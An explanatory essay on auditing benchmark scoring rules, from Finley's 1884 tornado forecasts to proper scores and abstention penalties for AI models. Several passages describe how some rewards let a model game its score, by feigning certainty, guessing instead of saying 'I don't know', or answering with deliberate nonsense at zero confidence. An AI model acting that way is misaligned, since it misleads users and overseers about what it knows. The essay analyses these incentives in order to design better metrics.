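# Auditing AI safety benchmark metrics: what behaviour do the scores reward?

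## How a metric can reward the wrong behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems. Its metric, or score, is the rule that turns a system's responses, and the correct answers where they are known, into a number. Developers rank systems by these numbers and train systems to raise them, so the choice of metric determines which behaviour they reward. Sometimes the best-scoring behaviour is one nobody wanted. For example, a confident guess may score higher than an honest "I don't know". Auditing a metric means working out from its formula which behaviour scores best. Meteorologists have debated their own scores in this way for generations, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

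The argument began with tornadoes. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experimental programme that forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools the results into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
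| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Of Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts, 2,708 (96.6%) were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) shows that Finley's forecasts had real skill. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions (1.8%), so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have been right about twice. Finley's 100 were right 28 times, roughly 15 times as often. Accuracy still ranked his forecasts below always predicting no tornado, which is a misranking, at least if the forecasts were meant to warn people about tornadoes.

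### Best responses and directives

Finley's 100 tornado forecasts account for the whole difference. He got 28 right and 72 wrong, so forecasting "no tornado" all 100 times would have given him 44 more correct forecasts and brought his total to 2,752, the same as the constant forecaster's.

A report is whatever the forecaster or system submits for scoring. Here it is a yes or a no, but elsewhere it may be a probability, an answer, a refusal or a set of attempts. A report's expected score is its average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each one. The best response, which statisticians call the Bayes act, is the report with the highest expected score. If the metric is accuracy and the forecaster thinks a tornado has probability $p$, forecasting one has an expected score of $p$ and forecasting none has an expected score of $1-p$. So the best response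 is "no tornado" whenever $p$ is below one half, even if $p$ is much higher than usual.

Finley's monthly figures illustrate the threshold. Among the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of 10 tornado predictions were correct, and Finley's overall accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for the constant forecast. In March, only 6 of 43 were correct, and Finley's accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 98.3% for the constant forecast.

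Accuracy can still be a sensible metric. It is monotone, meaning that it never gets worse when a system improves on some items and stays the same on the rest. Whether it suits a job depends on the directive, the stated rule for turning beliefs into reports. A metric is consistent with a directive if following the directive gives the best expected score. Accuracy is consistent with "forecast a tornado when one is more likely than not", but it is a poor match for any sensible rule about warnings. Murphy describes an 1890 paper in which Nichols already argued that more serious events justify warnings at lower probabilities.

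Suppose a missed tornado does nine times the harm of a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of a tornado, the expected harm is $9p$ from staying silent and $1-p$ from warning, so the right directive is to warn whenever $p$ is above 10%. A metric consistent with this directive gives 9 penalty points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Finley's forecasts receive 72 + 9 × 23 = 279 points, and the constant forecaster's receive 9 × 51 = 459. This reverses the earlier ranking, although the forecasts are the same. The reversal happens whenever a miss counts for more than about 2.6 false alarms.

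(The philosopher C. S. Peirce had a different repair within months: subtract the share of quiet occasions that drew a false alarm from the share of tornadoes forecast. Finley gets 0.52 and the constant forecaster gets 0, as does anyone who always forecasts a tornado, which makes the score equitable: every constant strategy has the same expected score.)

A different problem arises when nobody states a directive. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process generating the prices reported the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61 (lower is better), but the pessimist won on absolute error, an equally ordinary metric, 0.96 to 0.97.

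This happens because reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, while reporting the median minimises expected absolute error. In this skewed distribution the median is less than half the mean. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge report the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86 and the pessimist lost. The statistician had all the necessary information but had not been told which number to report. Gneiting recommends either disclosing the metric in advance or naming the quantity wanted and using a metric that is minimised in expectation by reporting it, rather than asking for a "best prediction" and picking an error measure afterwards.

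### Proper scores

When the report is a probability, the natural instruction is "state the probability you believe". A score is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The standard example of a strictly proper score is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, code the outcome as 1 or 0, take the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, and square it. Lower is better. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6. The honest report has an expected penalty of

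$$0.6\,(1-0.6)^2 + 0.4\,(0-0.6)^2 = 0.24.$$

If the honest report is 0.6, raising it to 0.65 increases the expected squared-error penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. Under absolute error, the same change lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and reporting complete certainty lowers it to 0.40.

| Report, when the belief is 0.6 | Expected squared penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
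| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.4000 | 0.40 |

A little algebra shows that the example is typical. With belief $p$ and report $x$, the expected squared penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when the report equals the belief and increases with the distance between them, so the score is also effective, meaning that it gets strictly worse in expectation as that distance grows. The expected absolute penalty, by contrast, is $p + (1-2p)x$. This is linear in $x$, so its minimum is at an end of the range, and the best response is to report 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. The absolute penalty therefore rewards maximal exaggeration, even though it looks like a minor variant of the score that rewards honesty.

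Some scores are proper but not strictly proper, which means that an honest report gets the best expected score but a dishonest one can match it. For example, if a score only checks whether a probability falls on the right side of one half, a forecaster who believes 0.6 does equally well by reporting 0.6 or 0.99, so the score does not discourage exaggeration.

Strict propriety concerns expected scores, so a forecaster who exaggerates can still get lucky on a single occasion. It also does not determine how imperfect forecasts rank against each other. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two imperfect forecasts of a quantity, one with a spread too wide by some factor and the other too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, ranks the wide forecast first. The continuous ranked probability score,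 which extends the Brier score to numerical quantities, ranks the narrow one first. Both scores are strictly proper, but this guarantees only that a perfect forecast ranks first in expectation, and real comparisons rarely include one.

### From chance hits to honest reports

Gilbert and the other critics of the 1880s worried mostly about forecasts that came true by luck. According to Murphy, they do not seem to have discussed how a score affects what a forecaster chooses to say. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) did discuss it. This three-page paper introduced the Brier score, in a version that runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern yes-or-no form. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since the scoring is often easier to analyse than the weather. Brier wrote that a verification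 scheme should influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". The bureau tried the score on some experimental rain forecasts and was criticised, which Brier attributed partly to forecasters' disillusionment at finding out how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Murphy and Harald Daan set out the idea of a directive, and of scores consistent with it, in 1985. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgement, match what happens, or benefit the people who use it. Murphy used "consistency" for the first of these, a property of forecasts, but here the word always describes a metric that fits a directive.

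*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave the general mathematical theory for scoring probability forecasts. It was first a report and became a widely used journal article in 2007. Gneiting's 2011 article did similar work for point forecasts, which consist of a single number.

### Why the idea carries over to AI

The best response to a scoring rule matters even if the language model answering a quiz doesn't know the rule or try to exploit it. Somebody may choose among systems by their scores, or a training process may adjust a system to raise its score. Either process gradually favours behaviour closer to the best response, even if nobody intends it.

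A weather model shows how an improper score can reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each built from five runs of a simulation. The five runs agreed too closely, with actual errors about 1.55 times as large as their spread suggested. To correct this, Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by whatever factor gave the best score. Four proper scores gave factors between 1.6 and 2.4, all of which increased the stated uncertainty. An appealing but improper score, the probability that the forecast had placed within one millibar of the observed pressure, gave a factor of 0.02. A second improper score gave 0.05. Either factor would make an already overconfident forecast nearly certain. This result came from a routine search for the highest score, not from forecasters hedging or protecting their careers.

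Training can push a model in the same direction. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were rewarded, and a common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the available evidence supports one of them at 60%, and the model draws its answer at random from its own output probabilities. If those probabilities match the evidence, the model is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it puts all its probability on the more likely answer, it is right with probability 0.60. These figures are 1 minus the absolute-error penalties in the table, and the best response is again to feign certainty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about this reward and predicts that a model trained on it will be overconfident. That prediction comes from the formula, and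 how overconfident a particular model becomes will depend on what else its training rewards.

Switching to a proper score helps, but it takes some care. In one experiment, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based solely on the Brier score of its stated uncertainty. This reward is strictly proper for the confidence, but the model also chooses the answer. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward for an answer that is right with probability $p$ is $1-p(1-p)$. That is 0.76 for an answer it believes at 60%, and 1 for an answer it knows is wrong and gives zero confidence. In principle, the model can therefore maximise its reward by deliberately answering with nonsense and stating zero confidence.

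*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this worry by adding a reward for correctness to the Brier term. For any answer, the expected reward is still highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, $p$. If the two terms have equal weight, the expected reward at that confidence is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Deliberate nonsense now has an expected reward of 0 and the 60% answer has one of 0.36, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest confidence.

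Benchmarks exert the same pressure less directly, through the people who read the scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, imagine two models with the same knowledge. When unsure, one signals its uncertainty and the other guesses. The guessing model scores higher under grading that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a developer who chooses between them by score will keep the model that guesses.

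Du notes that whether a score is strictly proper depends only on its formula. An auditor can therefore check this before seeing any data, and doesn't need to run a model or know what the model believes. But an audit of the formula will miss faults elsewhere in the benchmark.

A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities but does not correct for faults in the test data. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions and nothing marks which ones, the score rewards an honest probability of agreeing with the key, so a system certain of the truth does best by reporting 0.95. If the test questions or their answers have leaked into a system's training material, a system that has memorised the answers can be confident, honest and right on every item, and the score will correctly give it full marks. Finding the leak takes a search of the training data or a fresh set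 of questions.

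## The audit procedure and its tests

An audit of a metric has five steps, in this order:

1. Write down the exact formula, including its denominators and any cases it leaves out.
2. State the directive.
3. List every response open to the system.
4. Derive the response with the best expected score and compare it with the directive.
5. Test how the formula treats constant strategies, a corrected error and, where reports are probabilities, a report that is slightly off.

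Step 4 is conclusive when the algebra is manageable. If the metric is too complicated for that, a few made-up cases will often expose a fault sooner.

### The formula

Finding the formula can be hard. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their metric. Almost three-quarters gave no reason for choosing it, or said little more than that it was standard.

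The most common choice was "macro F1", which is the name of two different formulas. For any one category, precision is the share of a system's predictions of that category that are right, and recall is the share of the category's true members that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}.$$

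One version of macro F1 takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each category, then averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately across categories, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

As an extreme case, suppose a filter sorts 1,000 requests, of which 990 are harmless and 10 are harmful. It flags all the harmful ones and 980 of the harmless ones, so it gets 20 decisions right. The harmless category has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, and the harmful category has the reverse. Each category has an F1 of 0.02, so the first version, which averages the two F1 scores, gives 0.02. The second version calculates F1 from average precision and average recall, which are both about 0.505, so it gives about 0.505. Opitz quotes a team that entered a 2023 competition and had trained and validated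 its system without knowing that the organisers used the second version.

Denominators can also be zero. A filter that never flags anything has a precision of 0/0, and software may count this as 0, count it as 1 or drop the category from the average. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) fills some of these gaps with the expected score of a random guesser. That convention is sensible, but an auditor still has to find out which one a benchmark uses. The auditor also has to find out how the benchmark counts refusals, time-outs and answers that the grading software can't read. If a score divides correct answers by the number of questions answered, a system that answers one question correctly and skips 99 gets 100%.

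### The directive

The directive depends on what people will do with the system's output. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) complain in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* that researchers too often pick a measure because others in their field use it. They cite a meta-analysis of classification studies in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates.

One of their examples is a fraud detector that catches 99% of fraudulent transactions and correctly passes 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate. That could be disastrous if staff have to investigate each flag by hand, but it may be acceptable if a flag only sends the customer a text message. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a directive is needed to distinguish them.

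The audit can go ahead even when nobody has stated a directive. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, point out that the metric's best response then becomes the directive by default, because optimisers follow it. The auditor can derive that best response and ask whether anyone would have chosen it as a directive.

The choice of metric can affect more than a system's rank. In a 2017 SemEval contest on the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked 37 systems by average recall over three categories. The system with the highest accuracy came fifth. Two systems tied for first place, and Opitz found that the one listed first had 555 citations and the other 271, while none of the next six had more than 30. Citations are a very coarse measure of influence, as Opitz says, but the drop is steep for systems with such close scores.

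### The responses, and the best one

Auditors can most easily overlook responses that no sensible person would give. For example, a reward based only on the Brier score of a model's confidence gives full marks to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but an audit can miss this if that response is not on its list. The list should also include giving every item the same answer, saying nothing, refusing, giving several answers at once and, where the model reports a probability, every number from 0 to 1.

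A score for seasonal weather forecasts, published in 2005, shows how far the best response can be from the obvious one. The forecaster gives probabilities that the season will fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of the historical record. The score starts from a table of points for each combination of category and outcome (multiplied by nine here to avoid fractions):

| Category forecast | Outcome: lowest | Outcome: middle | Outcome: highest |
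|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | −1 | −7 |
| Middle | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Highest | −7 | −1 | 8 |

It then averages the points for the actual outcome, using the forecaster's stated probabilities as weights.

Taggart and Loveday consider a forecaster who gives three categories, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 5%, 65% and 30%. Declaring the lowest category 100% certain has an expected score of −2.35 points, compared with 0.95 for the middle one and 1.40 for the highest. The honest forecast's expected score is the average of these three, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, which is 0.92. The forecaster therefore expects to score more by declaring the highest category certain, despite believing that it has a 30% chance.

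Two features of the score cause this. A correct forecast of an extreme earns four times as much as a correct forecast of the middle. The score is also linear in the stated probabilities, like the absolute penalty in the previous section, so some completely certain forecast is always a best response.

### Constant strategies

The simplest test is to give the same response to every item and calculate the score. Under an equitable metric, every constant response gets the same score. Accuracy is far from equitable. On Finley's tornado data, always forecasting "no tornado" scores 98.2%, while always forecasting "tornado" scores 1.8%.

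Peirce's fix, now called the Peirce score, is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523, while always forecasting a tornado and never forecasting one both score 0. Forecasting tornadoes at random a fifth of the time has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

F1 fails the test. Suppose half of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 250 of the 500 harmful ones while wrongly flagging 25 harmless ones. Its F1 is 500/775, or 0.645. Flagging every request gives 1,000/1,500, or 0.667. Someone who considers a miss about twice as bad as a false alarm could accept that ranking, but a developer who tuned a filter for F1 might be surprised that flagging every request, whatever it contains, scores higher. The Peirce score is 0.45 for the filter and 0 for flagging every request.

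This makes equitability look like something every metric should have. The trouble appears when one derives the best response. On Finley's data, the Peirce score is equivalent to awarding about 54 points for a correct tornado forecast, 0.0185 points for a correct "no tornado" and −1 for any error, and then averaging. If the forecaster gives a tornado probability $p$, forecasting one is better when

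$$54p-(1-p) > -p+0.0185\,(1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ is above 1.8%. That is the base rate. The Peirce score is therefore consistent with the directive "forecast a tornado whenever one is more likely than usual", which suits someone for whom a miss does 54 times the harm of a false alarm. With the nine-to-one costs used earlier, the right threshold was 10%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 5% should then stay silent, but will expect a better Peirce score from issuing a warning.

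Taggart and Loveday prove that this holds generally. If a metric assigns one fixed penalty to misses and another to false alarms, it is equitable only when the threshold implied by the penalties equals the base rate. So a designer who requires equitability for yes-or-no forecasts cannot also choose the penalties freely.

Gösgens and colleagues compared six cut-offs for turning the probabilities from a rain model at Yandex's weather service into a yes or no. The comparisons covered 12 days and 12 forecast horizons, from ten minutes to two hours. Their metrics included accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-events correctly identified. Balanced accuracy always ranks systems in the same order as the Peirce score. The two metrics ranked the cut-offs differently in 96.5% of comparisons, with accuracy favouring high cut-offs and balanced accuracy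 favouring low ones.

With more than two categories, the best response can become stranger. SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) is a widely used score for rainfall forecasts, including forecasts from machine-learning models. It divides rainfall into dry, light and heavy, with the line between light and heavy set by the local climate. Taggart and Loveday take a forecaster who gives these categories probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%. The best forecast depends on where the forecaster is:

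| Share of days that are dry in the local climate | Best forecast under SEEPS |
|---|---|
| 30% | Dry |
| 50% | Light |
| 80% | Heavy |

In the driest of these climates the best response is the category with one chance in ten.

They also imagine a single weather system crossing nine places, whose usual chance of rain runs from 10% to 90%. At every place, the forecaster believes there is a 65% chance of some rain and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm, and expects 2.9 mm on average. Under another equitable score, the best single-number forecast falls from 11.6 mm in the driest place to 0 mm in the wettest. A weather model could therefore improve its score by predicting too much rain in dry regions and too little in wet ones.

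In a safety benchmark, the share of harmful requests corresponds to the climate. Suppose a filter estimates that a request has a 30% chance of being harmful. To maximise its expected Peirce score, it should flag the request if 10% of the benchmark's requests are harmful, and pass it if 50% are. That might be what the developers want if the filter is meant to pick out unusually suspicious requests. But if it is meant to prevent harm without blocking too many harmless requests, the threshold shouldn't depend on the share of harmful requests in the test set.

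Equitability also conflicts with strict propriety. When the true probability equals the base rate, an equitable score gives all forecasts the same expected score, so the honest forecast can't be uniquely best. Taggart and Loveday construct scores that are both equitable and proper, but these leave a lot of room for dishonesty. For a yes-or-no event, their score depends only on whether the stated probability is above the base rate. For temperature, suppose the daily maximum at a place averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster expects 28 with a standard deviation of 4. Under one such score, the forecaster could announce 32 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 and have the same expected score as with an honest forecast.

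For these reasons it seems better to use constant strategies as a check than to require equitability. Taggart and Loveday see no reason in principle why all constant forecasts should score the same, since some are better calibrated than others. They suggest the best constant forecast may be a more meaningful baseline. Benchmark developers could print its score under the ranking. If a system scores lower, either the system is useless or the metric doesn't suit the task, as with accuracy for Finley's forecasts.

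### Correcting one error

The monotonicity test corrects one error in a set of results and checks whether the score falls. Such a fall would be hard to defend under any directive.

The exact requirement varies. Opitz requires that an extra correct prediction never lowers the score and an extra error never raises it, but allows either to leave the score unchanged. Gösgens and colleagues are stricter. In their ordinary form of monotonicity, the set of items is fixed, and turning an error into a correct answer must raise the score. In their strong form the number of items can change too: adding a correctly handled item must raise the score, and so must removing an error. (They exclude some degenerate cases, such as a system that gives every item the same label.)

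F1 meets Opitz's requirement and the ordinary form, but fails the strong form. Finley's F1 for tornadoes is 56/151, or 0.371. Correcting one false alarm raises it to 56/150, or 0.373. But adding 10,000 correct forecasts of "no tornado" to his record would leave his F1 at 0.371, because the formula doesn't count them.

Whether this omission matters again depends on the directive. For search, it is harmless and even convenient, because a search engine shouldn't get credit for the millions of irrelevant pages it didn't return. It does matter for a filter that is supposed to leave ordinary users alone, because passing harmless requests is half of its job.

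Other popular metrics fail in worse ways. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the predicted and true labels. With two categories it satisfies even the strong form, but Gösgens and colleagues give a counterexample with three. In it, a system labels nine items, with one in category A, seven in B and one in C. It labels the A and the C correctly but labels every B as an A, which gives a Matthews coefficient of 0.411. If it also gets one of the B items right, accuracy rises from 2/9 to 3/9, but the coefficient falls to 0.400.

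The ratio falls because its denominator includes a term for how varied the system's predictions are, and the corrected answer makes them more varied. The numerator grows by a third, from 9 to 12, but the denominator grows by 37%, from 21.9 to 30.

Weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each category in proportion to the category's size, can rise when a system makes an additional mistake. Opitz proves this with calculus, but a small example also shows it. A system that labels 10 A items correctly and mislabels 90 B items as C has a weighted F1 of 0.100. If it then mislabels an eleventh A item as C, its weighted F1 rises to 0.104, because category A, where the system does well, now has more weight. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer this metric to plain accuracy.

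Some desirable properties of a metric are incompatible. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no metric for yes-or-no classification can be monotone, give all random guessers the same expected score and behave like a distance. The distance property is useful when the answer key is only approximately right, because it limits how far a system that is close to the key can be from the truth. They would always keep monotonicity, and would give up the distance property if an application doesn't need it. For applications that do, they offer a metric that gives random guessers only approximately the same expected score.

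### Reports that are slightly off

Besides strict propriety, it seems natural to ask that a report close to the truth should do better than one further away. Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, named this property effectiveness and defined it relative to a chosen measure of distance between forecasts. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, put it as a comparison. If $G$ is the distance, $p$ the belief, and $q$ and $r$ two possible reports, then

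$$G(p,q)<G(p,r)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\text{ has a better expected score than }r.$$

Friedman proved that the Brier score is effective for a suitable distance. The logarithmic score behaves differently. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome. The table shows how much each report's expected penalty exceeds that of an honest report when the true probability is 0.9.

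| Report | Distance from 0.9 | Excess Brier penalty | Excess log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |

The report of 0.99 is slightly closer to the truth than the report of 0.80, so its excess Brier penalty is slightly smaller. But its excess log penalty is about four times as large, because it assigns only a 1% chance to an outcome that happens 10% of the time.

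Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, argued that this is not a fault in the log score. Others had defended effectiveness as a kind of monotonicity that keeps forecasters close to their true beliefs. Nau showed that effectiveness adds transitivity to strict propriety, and considered transitivity hard to justify as a demand on behaviour.

Under any strictly proper score, moving a report further from the forecaster's belief in the same direction always worsens its expected score. Take a forecaster who believes 0.9 and compare reports of 0.95 and 0.99. Reporting 0.95 would be better for someone who believed 0.95, and reporting 0.99 would be better for someone who believed 0.99. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the belief, so it changes sign only once, somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99. At a belief of 0.9, reporting 0.95 is therefore still better.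 Effectiveness adds something only for reports that err in different directions, like 0.80 and 0.99.

Transitivity is relevant because distance is symmetric, meaning A is as far from B as B is from A. For example, suppose three people forecast the same three outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Cat | 30% | 10% | 60% |

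Suppose Ann had to submit somebody else's forecast. Under the log score, her expected loss would be 0.57 with Cat's and 0.76 with Ben's, so she would choose Cat's. By the same calculation, Cat would choose Ben's and Ben would choose Ann's. If the log score were effective for some distance, Ann would have to be closer to Cat than to Ben, Cat closer to Ben than to Ann, and Ben closer to Ann than to Cat. The distance from Ann to Cat would then be smaller than itself, which is impossible, so the log score isn't effective for any distance. Under the Brier score, each of the three would be indifferent between the other two forecasts.

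There seems to be little reason to worry about this cycle, since all three do best by submitting their own forecasts, and in most settings they can. They can't when the available reports are restricted, as in the situation that prompted the debate. Suppose a chatbot is 90% sure but can display only 80% or 99% confidence. Its best response is 99% under the Brier score but 80% under the log score. An auditor who finds a restricted menu should therefore work out the best response for each belief, because distance alone doesn't determine whether overstating by 9 points is worse than understating by 10.

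### When proper scores disagree

Proper scores can also rank forecasts differently when reports are unrestricted, as they did with the wide and narrow forecasts earlier. The difference can be severe for rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, one system reports 0.01% and another reports 5%.

| Report | Excess Brier penalty | Excess log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
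| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

The Brier score puts the first system well ahead, and the log score puts the second ahead. Propriety can't decide between them.

The costs of errors can. Suppose the people who rely on the forecast can take a precaution that costs a fraction $c$ of the harm it would prevent. They should take it whenever the probability of harm is above $c$. If the true probability is $p$ and the system reports $x$, the report misleads them only if $c$ lies between $p$ and $x$. In that case their expected loss, as a fraction of the harm, is the gap between $c$ and $p$. Both excess penalties turn out to be sums of these losses over all the values of $c$ between $p$ and $x$, with different weights:

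$$\text{Brier: }\int 2\,|c-p|\,dc \qquad\qquad \text{log: }\int \frac{|c-p|}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

The Brier score weights every value of $c$ equally, while the log score gives far more weight to values near 0 and 1. Under the log score, a precaution that becomes worth taking at a probability of 0.1% counts about 29 times as much as one that becomes worth taking at 3%.

The ranking reverses because the two reports mislead different people. The report of 0.01% misleads those whose threshold for acting is between 0.01% and 1%, while the report of 5% misleads those whose threshold is between 1% and 5%. If the event is a catastrophe and the precaution is easy, with a threshold of 0.1%, the first system is dangerous because its users won't act when they should. If the precaution is burdensome and worth taking only above 2%, the second system leads users to take it needlessly, while the first does no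 damage. Choosing a proper score means deciding how much each of these cases matters, and somebody has to base that decision on the actual harm and burden involved.

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, argues on other grounds for the log score where rankings matter. With three or more possible answers, the Brier score depends on how a forecaster spreads probability over the wrong ones. If a question has four options, one student might give the right answer 50% and put the other 50% on a single wrong answer, while another gives the right answer 45% and divides the rest evenly among the three wrong ones. The second student gets the better Brier score, 0.40 against 0.50, despite giving the right answer less probability. Bickel notes that students tend to find this unfair.

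The log score avoids the problem because it depends only on the probability given to the right answer. An old proof shows that no other proper score has this property, and *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) strengthens it by removing the assumption that the score is a smooth function. That is a good reason to use the log score in an exam, but it is irrelevant to whether a cheap precaution against a rare disaster deserves 29 times the weight of a more expensive one.

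In practice, proper scores usually produce similar rankings on everyday questions. Bickel collected five years of results from a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four possible answers. The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on single questions and was 0.991 over the whole exam. An older experiment, in which 72 people forecast share prices, found lower correlations, between 0.768 and 0.938 in its ten sessions. But even with a correlation of 0.99, the top two can change places, and none of these tests covered events with a probability of 1%.

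If nobody can say how serious each type of error is, publishing several scores is reasonable. Hand and colleagues warn that this may leave some systems with no agreed order, because each does better on some measures and worse on others. It can even produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

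## Accuracy and hallucination scores when a model may say "I don't know"

Most benchmarks of factual knowledge give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Abstaining here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, which is different from refusing a harmful request, a behaviour with its own metrics. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best response whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

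A mid-2025 review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". Most of the ten came from two composite leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations (plausible falsehoods), so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer.

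Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding another hallucination benchmark won't help much, because a developer who makes a model abstain to score better on it will score worse on all the others. They want to change how the existing benchmarks are scored instead.

Scoring has changed only a little since then. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, still finds no credit for declining in four well-known benchmarks, though all four date from 2019 to 2021. The Intelligence Index, a current composite ranking of language models, is probably a better guide to present practice. Its November 2026 documentation, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, lists nine evaluations, and the component designed to reward declining has a weight of 5%. A refined version of Humanity's Last Exam has a weight of 10%. In that test, the model is asked how confident it is, but the score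 counts only correct answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual repair is to subtract $k$ points for a wrong answer and keep 0 for abstaining. If a model thinks its answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it then has an expected score of

$$p-k(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above $k/(k+1)$.

| Penalty $k$ | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
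| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

A designer can also start from an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than $t$ sure" and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match it, at $t/(1-t)$. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly pair a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to 67%.) On a four-option test, a penalty of one-third makes blind guessing worth nothing on average, but it still rewards a guess from anyone who can rule out one option.

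Rewarding abstention is equivalent to penalising wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$, the best response is again to answer when $p$ is above $t$. This score is the penalised score with $k$ added and the result divided by $k+1$, so the two scores always rank systems in the same order.

The penalised score is also monotone. Turning an error into an abstention raises it, as does turning an abstention into a correct answer.

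Some exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. They propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, and doing this in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, not only in specialised ones.

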